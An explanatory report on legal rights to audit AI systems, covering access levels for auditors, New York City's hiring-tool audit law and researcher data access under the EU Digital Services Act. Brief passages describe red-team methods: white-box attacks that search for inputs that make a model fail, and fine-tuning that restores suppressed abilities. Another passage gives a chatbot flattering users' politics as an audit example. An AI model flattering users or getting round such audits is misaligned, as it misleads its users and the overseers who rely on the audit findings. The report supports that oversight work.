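# Third-party auditing rights in AI law and why they are uncommon

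## What a right to audit an AI system consists of

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by a body independent of that company. The auditor compares its findings with stated criteria and writes a report, much as financial auditors do with company accounts and testing laboratories do with consumer products. A right to audit is a legal power to carry out this examination even without the company's consent, and the company must give the auditor access to whatever the law specifies.

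As of December 2026, governments are giving their own agencies more power to inspect AI developers, and lawmakers have begun to require developers to hire firms to audit them, as Illinois did in 2026. A right for researchers or civil society groups to examine a model is still the rarest kind of audit right.

Terms for auditing AI systems are used loosely, so two bills can both use the word "audit" but require quite different work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system.

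### Checking the company or testing the model

A compliance audit checks whether a company does what a law, or its own published policy, requires. The auditor might read release checklists, interview staff and compare the paperwork with what people actually do, without sending the model a prompt. A model evaluation directly tests what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold under attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of the leading developers to do both, but a statute can easily require only one.

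Either kind of audit can find no problems and still mislead, because a company can fully follow a safety plan that is too weak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) therefore separates compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the plan is good enough for the risks. The gap is widest where developers write their own plans, as they do in California. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Verification is not worth much if a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from Brundage and colleagues.

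A model evaluation can describe the tested model accurately and still give a wrong picture of the company, because developers run many versions at once, some with fewer safeguards than the public product. They can also change the tested version a week later by adding a tool or loosening a filter.

### Permission and right

Almost all outside testing so far has depended on the developer's permission. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice at the end of 2025, participation was voluntary, contracts were typically confidential, and evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Published commitments can let the company decide whether outside testing happens, and outsiders then cannot require it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that begins "If we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing".

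The company also decides how much time evaluators get. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A contract can give an evaluator firmer access than permission alone, at least for one engagement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in advance, so that a developer cannot narrow them midway or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. It also acknowledges that nobody can foresee every form of access an evaluator will need. Unlike a statutory right, though, a contract still requires the company's agreement.

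How useful the right is depends on how it is drafted. The EU code, for instance, calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill that gap.

### Four kinds of outsider

The retained auditor is a firm that the developer chooses and pays, as companies do with their financial auditors. Because the firm works under contract and must keep what it learns confidential, the developer can show it a great deal. But an auditor that depends on a few large clients for its income may go easy on them, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples.

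A government can instead have its regulator appoint the expert, so the company cannot choose a lenient one. The regulator also lends the expert its legal powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the main example, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) reads it as covering evaluations by both the EU's AI Office and third-party evaluators. How well this arrangement works depends on the government's ability to find people who understand the models.

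Vetted researchers choose their own research questions, and a regulator approves them to request non-public data. The EU created this procedure for large online platforms and search engines.

Uninvited researchers and civil society groups have no contract or appointment, and usually work with the public product through an ordinary account. They can ask what they like, but they have the least access of any auditor and the most legal exposure. They often first need a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit, a prosecution or a suspended account. In bills, "safe harbour" can also mean reduced penalties for a company that finds its own violations through auditing, reports them promptly and fixes them.

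### How deep the access goes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of auditors' access to AI systems. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. A single harmful answer is enough to prove that a failure exists, but testing this way is a poor way to prove that a failure does not exist, because nobody can try every input. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

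Black-box access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it works on any system, whatever its internals, and records how the system actually behaves. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access several things a paying customer would not normally get: models without refusal training, versions with the safety filters switched off, and the model's written-out reasoning.

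White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (its internal signals as it handles an input), and usually modify the model too. Casper and colleagues describe how attack algorithms can then use the model's internals to search for inputs that make it fail. They also describe how further training on a few examples can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer thought it had suppressed.

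Their clearest example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by shifting its answers to suit their politics. To show that it does not, black-box tests can only provide examples in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, that is much stronger evidence. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

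Casper and colleagues treat access to training data and internal documents as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with all of a model's weights but no documents could not tell how the developer collected the training data or what the developer's own tests found. Researchers with access to widely used training sets discovered child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test records can show whether a model did badly on a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers did not try hard. Brundage and colleagues, however, count training data as part of white-box access, so a statute that uses "white-box access" without defining it could lead to disputes over what it covers.

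Deeper access raises fears of leaks, and the usual answer is structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used the term for controlled, arm's-length interaction with a model instead of open release. In an audit, it means deeper access under technical, physical and contractual controls, so that the auditor never holds a copy of the model. The auditor might build tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues warn that some readings of a model's internals could let an auditor reconstruct its weights, and they call the design of interfaces for structured access an open area of research.

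### What 3,000 clean answers prove

If an auditor with black-box access sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen queries and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the model's true failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of queries. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for trials in which no patient had a side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

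The auditor can then multiply that rate by the number of queries in real use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate failures at deployment scale. At 100 million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and at that volume the same bound allows 2.5 million failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day at 100 million queries, the auditor would need about 300 million answers with no failures.

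The 100,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. A model that failed once in a hundred queries would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the test has largely ruled out a failure rate that high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues on this basis that a clean result from a modest test is real evidence about common harms, but is less informative about rare ones. The arithmetic also assumes that the test queries are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. People trying to break safeguards do not send random queries, so the 0.1% may mean very little for them.

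Grey-box access helps here because it reveals the probabilities underlying an answer, which show how close each query came to producing a failure, while a sampled answer shows only a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured those probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and extrapolated from the ten highest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, their forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude, and the step from 3,000 queries to 100 million is more than four.

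Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps more than making it longer. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in an ordinary test designed to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. White-box tools are one way to build such attacks.

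Casper and colleagues say deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. The methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, and even full access to one model won't reveal another that the developer never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance according to what they could still miss. They are very uncertain about the costs.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What can still escape |
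|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, several model versions, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box, training data, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
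| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of yet |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was very difficult at that point and level 4 was infeasible.

### Six questions for any audit clause

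1. **Who gets access?** A clause may cover a retained auditor, a government's expert, a vetted researcher or anyone at all, and it may limit the right to people with particular credentials.
2. **Access to what?** "Records", "the system" and "the model" are different things. A right to records may never reach the model, and a right to query the model may never reach the records.
3. **Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?** The same company can do both. At their third level and above, Brundage and colleagues would have the money come from somebody else.
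4. **Who sees the findings?** A full report might go to the board or a regulator while the public gets a summary, or nothing.
5. **What protects the outsider?** Retained auditors can negotiate terms. Uninvited researchers need the law, or the company, to shield them.
6. **What happens if the company refuses?** The law might impose a fine or let a regulator order access. An auditor can also draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and treat an unjustified refusal as a mark against the company. If nothing happens, the company is still only giving permission.

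## New York City's audit law for hiring software, 2016 to 2025

Two outside studies did much to create public demand for audits of algorithms, and neither needed the companies' cooperation. In 2016, journalists at the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who faced none, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

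ProPublica had records but no access to the program, so it could show that the errors differed by race but not why. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true. Researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also mean the same chance of reoffending in each. Whether a tool looks fair can therefore depend on the measure chosen.

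"Gender Shades" (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, used black-box access to test face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. It measured how often each product got the person's sex wrong in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. Across the three products, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Any customer could have run the same test, although companies sometimes threaten outside testers with legal action. Hiring software is harder to test this way because vendors sell it to employers, and an applicant sees at most her own result.

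The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would have companies assess their own automated systems. The 2019 version would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess the impact of their high-risk systems. Companies would have consulted independent auditors only "if reasonably possible" and could have kept the assessments private. Later versions would also require companies to send summaries to the commission, but companies would still do the assessing. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the latest version in June 2025. It went to the Senate's commerce committee, and Congress has not passed it.

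The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, after two rounds of draft rules.

### What the law requires

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

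The final rules, which appear with the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore covers a tool whose score counts for 40% of a decision when two other criteria count for 30% each. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises one of the others to 40%, the law normally no longer covers the tool. The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific job, so software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite is exempt.

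The employer or the vendor usually hires the auditor. The rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. Otherwise, the auditor need only be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios the auditor calculated. The employer can keep the full report private. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer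 one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Neither the statute nor the rules give the auditor a right to see the model, its code or its training data, or to send the tool a test application. The rules' minimum calculations require only a record of who applied and how they fared.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women to the next round:

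| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, but not for age or disability. The calculation compares only outcomes, so it cannot show whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

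American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and keep using the tool. The city's 2023 guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action on the results, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Local Law 144 would even let an employer keep using a tool from one of the rules' worked examples, which scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, from a group of only 12 applicants.

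For tools that score every applicant instead of selecting a few, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss unequal outcomes for applicants. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish perfectly even ratios although nearly everyone in that top 5% was a man. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the main weaknesses of the published audits, measures that do not represent how employers use the tools.

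They also found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. In the example above, suppose 20 more people had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected all of them. If all 20 were men, the men's selection rate would drop to 40/120 and the women's ratio would rise to 0.90. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would drop to 24/100 and the ratio would fall to 0.60. In either case, the audit would report 0.75 and note that it had left out 20 people.

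### Employers decide whether the law applies

In the autumn of 2023 Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students searched for 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were over-represented. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

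They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell how many of the 95% of employers with no visible audit report were breaking the law. An employer might not use software of this kind, might have decided that its software does not meet the law's definition, or might have posted the report somewhere obscure. It could also be breaking the law, for example by using a covered tool and withholding an unflattering audit. These cases look the same from outside. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the investigator sees no evidence of compliance but lacks the information to call that a violation.

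This failure comes mainly from how the law defines a covered tool. Whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight an employer gives its output, which only the employer knows and does not have to disclose. Two companies can therefore use the same software on the same applicant and have different legal duties to that applicant. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues would instead define a covered tool by its purpose, so that any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

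A longer and wider search found few more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap, like the Cornell figures, is a poor measure of violations. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has become fairer.

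The City Council has since considered a much broader rule, Introduction 2602, at its October 2026 hearing on AI. The bill would require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this could amount to a system of advance approval and cover widely used, low-risk software. A definition based on purpose, like the one Wright and colleagues suggest, would cover far less and still take the decision away from employers.

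### Enforcement by complaint

Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results, because a low impact ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone suing it for discrimination. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones, though the study could not prove it.

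Even that fine was unlikely, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and applicants who did not know that software had rejected them had no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had placed test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

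The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. This does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 as companies with published audits. The department had therefore missed potential violations in public documents, at companies that had made some effort to comply. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

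Those errors were failures of enforcement, since the department could have caught them without a wider definition or more access. It is less clear how far the law itself limited the department's power to enforce it. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

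It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells help with bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.)

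The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, along with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The firm's publication does not mention any case brought under Local Law 144.

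### Auditors without access to the tool

Most employers lease their hiring software, so the vendor holds the model and the training data. The city can regulate employers that hire within its borders but has little authority over a developer based elsewhere, which is one reason the law puts the duty on employers alone. Wright and colleagues note that, as a result, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the tool's inner workings. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors had trouble getting even the data they needed.

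An auditor in this position knows less than ProPublica did about COMPAS. The journalists could compare scores with what defendants went on to do, but a bias audit need not include data on how the people hired performed or how those rejected would have performed. If the ratio for women is 0.75, the auditor cannot tell from the required figures whether the tool penalises gaps in employment, has learned from a biased hiring history, or received a different mix of applicants.

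An employer's published audit may not use that employer's own data. The rules let employers with the same tool pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs, as long as each contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. The pooled results can look acceptable even if the tool works badly for one company's applicants. When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standard for how to create it.

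A right to query the tool would have helped with several of these problems. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or another clue to sex or race, and see whether the scores differ. This would work even where applicants had not stated their sex or race, which the city does not allow auditors to infer. White-box access could help explain any difference the auditor found. But neither kind of access would have helped with an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it, because that employer would have had no auditor.

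After the Comptroller's review, the department agreed to use demonstrations of hiring tools and examine system documentation in its own investigations. Auditors still depend on what employers and vendors choose to show them.

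## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act, 2020 to 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors and researchers a legal right to see a company's data, which New York's hiring law does not. No other law comes as close to a public right to examine an AI product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the DSA in December 2020 to regulate online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It became law in 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024, according to European Sources Online. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, although the law's drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

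Those rules apply to Commission-designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 of them. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year under Article 34 and reduce them under Article 35. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

### Three ways in

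Article 37 requires each company to pay at least once a year for an independent audit of its compliance with its duties under the Act. According to the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, the company must answer the auditor's questions and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year, and may not work for it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

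The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it will not. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators get the full report. The auditor still works under contract to the company, as defined in the Commission's audit rules on the legal database EUR-Lex.

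Article 40(4) covers researchers who want non-public data. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets them and then requires the company to share the data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the service and lets researchers collect it in bulk instead of reading one page at a time. Researchers apply directly to the company and need no affiliation, so non-profit groups can apply too.

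| Provision | Who gets access | To what | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | An audit firm | All relevant data and premises | The company, which hires the firm |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data on systemic risks | The national regulator |
| Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including at non-profits | Data already public on the service | The company, supervised by the Commission |

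### One request, step by step

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first requests under Article 40(4). Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public material, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

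The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure. Companies must publish a catalogue of their data, but researchers can also request data that is not in it. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch regulator for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They later learned that the Dutch regulator could only give an opinion. Because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision under Irish law.

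The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it explains why. On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. It found that the team had not said enough about its independence, its data security, its need for the data or what it would publish. The team also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi think such sensitive data justifies a heavy burden of proof. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which would be hard for a small civil society group without such staff.

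If the application had succeeded, the regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" setting out the data, the deadline and the form of access. The researchers might receive the data from the company or work on it in a secure environment run by the company or a third party, which is a form of structured access. The company is not allowed to add its own limits on how the researchers store the data or which standard tools they use to analyse it.

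TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for an amendment and propose an alternative. It could argue either that it did not have the data or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator would then have had another 15 days to decide. According to the delegated act's preamble, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, but they can justify changing how researchers get the data. If a company worries about trade secrets, the regulator might therefore require researchers to work in a more tightly controlled environment.

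A company that disagrees with the regulator's decision has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, mediation must begin within 20 working days of the request and end within another 40. If the two sides do not agree, the regulator's decision stands, although the company can go to court at any stage. If every step took the maximum time, the process would last nearly eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

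### Few requests and no data by May 2026

By May 20, 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, no researcher had obtained data under Article 40(4), though regulators were getting closer to granting access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators had received 49 applications, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Many more had seemed likely before the launch, when 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator planned a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*.

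One of the first applicants was AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems. Its request concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. AlgorithmWatch fears that people who read the summaries will stop visiting the news sites that supply the information. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch says it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary.

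Researchers cannot answer this question with black-box access. AlgorithmWatch could find errors in the summaries by itself, and in September 2025 it found several that still listed Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. But only Google has complete records of what its users do after seeing a summary. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this study. They did not mention any data it had received, and AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only the request.

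AlgorithmWatch had made one earlier request, in February 2024, on the day it expected Article 40(4) to take effect. It asked for data about the use of chatbots ahead of the European Parliament elections. The delegated act was not ready, and the procedure did not start until 20 months later.

### The fine on X

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023, so there is more evidence of how it works. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Of this, 40 million euros was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the other breaches concerned X's misleading "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. The US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision under subpoena and released it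 in January 2026, and the committee's Republican majority called the decision secret censorship.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how X handled researchers' applications for data. For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Only three employees worked on them, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to respond. It sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it could hardly claim that the data was too sensitive to share.

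The decision also shows how the Commission interprets the Act. A company may not use fees to restrict research on public data, reject researchers because they have no institution or live outside the EU, or use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. Research on systemic risks can cover how people misuse a service as well as how the company designed it.

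In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Act. X promised free access, faster screening and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had advised that both the audit measures and the plan as a whole were too weak.

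Even if X keeps these promises, the data may be poor. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, tested the research interfaces of Meta and TikTok. They recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts through the interfaces. Instagram's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. Much of the missing data concerned the companies' own decisions, such as whether they had labelled a post as AI-made or shown it to fewer people. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts independently.

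### The first audits

Bekavac and Palmieri similarly criticize the yearly audits under Article 37, saying that auditors have mostly checked whether companies have the right procedures, which shows little about whether those procedures reduce harm. The audit rules are more ambitious, calling for a "reasonable" level of assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the auditor has not missed any misstatements.

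According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X received the only critical audit report in the first round and then switched auditors. Article 37 does not prevent this, because it limits how long a company can keep an auditor but not how soon it can replace one. The auditor's right to see all relevant data is therefore less useful than it seems, since an auditor that uses it aggressively may lose the client.

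Publication could help, because others can then judge the auditor's work. However, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built an AI tool to search the reports.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to March, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027. Those duties include yearly risk assessments, independent audits and access for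 researchers.

According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission concluded that ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the Act, calling it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. Some lawyers had doubted that a chatbot could qualify. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that this definition covers a written answer as well as a list of links.

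The right of access therefore depends on what a product does and how many Europeans use it, not on how capable or dangerous its model is. An unreleased model would not be covered, however dangerous, and neither would a chatbot with 44 million European users. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X.

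### What researchers could get from OpenAI

Vetted researchers have the strongest claim to records of how people use ChatGPT search. The delegated act's examples of data they can request include what individual users saw and did, how a company personalises recommendations, the results of tests of new features, and changes to moderation systems. For ChatGPT, this could mean records of which websites it cited, how often users opened them, and what OpenAI's tests found before it changed how the system selects sources. A researcher could use these records, which are not visible from an ordinary account, to check whether a model update had reduced the number of readers ChatGPT sends to local newspapers.

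Article 40(12) is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network, because posts are often visible to everyone, while ChatGPT writes each answer for one user. If "publicly accessible" data includes answers anyone could get by typing a question, the Commission's reasoning in the X case suggests that OpenAI's terms could not forbid eligible researchers from sending ChatGPT search thousands of automated queries. That would amount to a legal right to black-box access. If the phrase covers only already published material, researchers would get much less. The Act does not define the phrase, and Bekavac and Palmieri report that Meta has changed its own definition three times.

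OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator will decide on requests for OpenAI's non-public data. A researcher who applied in early January 2027 might not get a decision until about May.

### Chat, training data and the model itself

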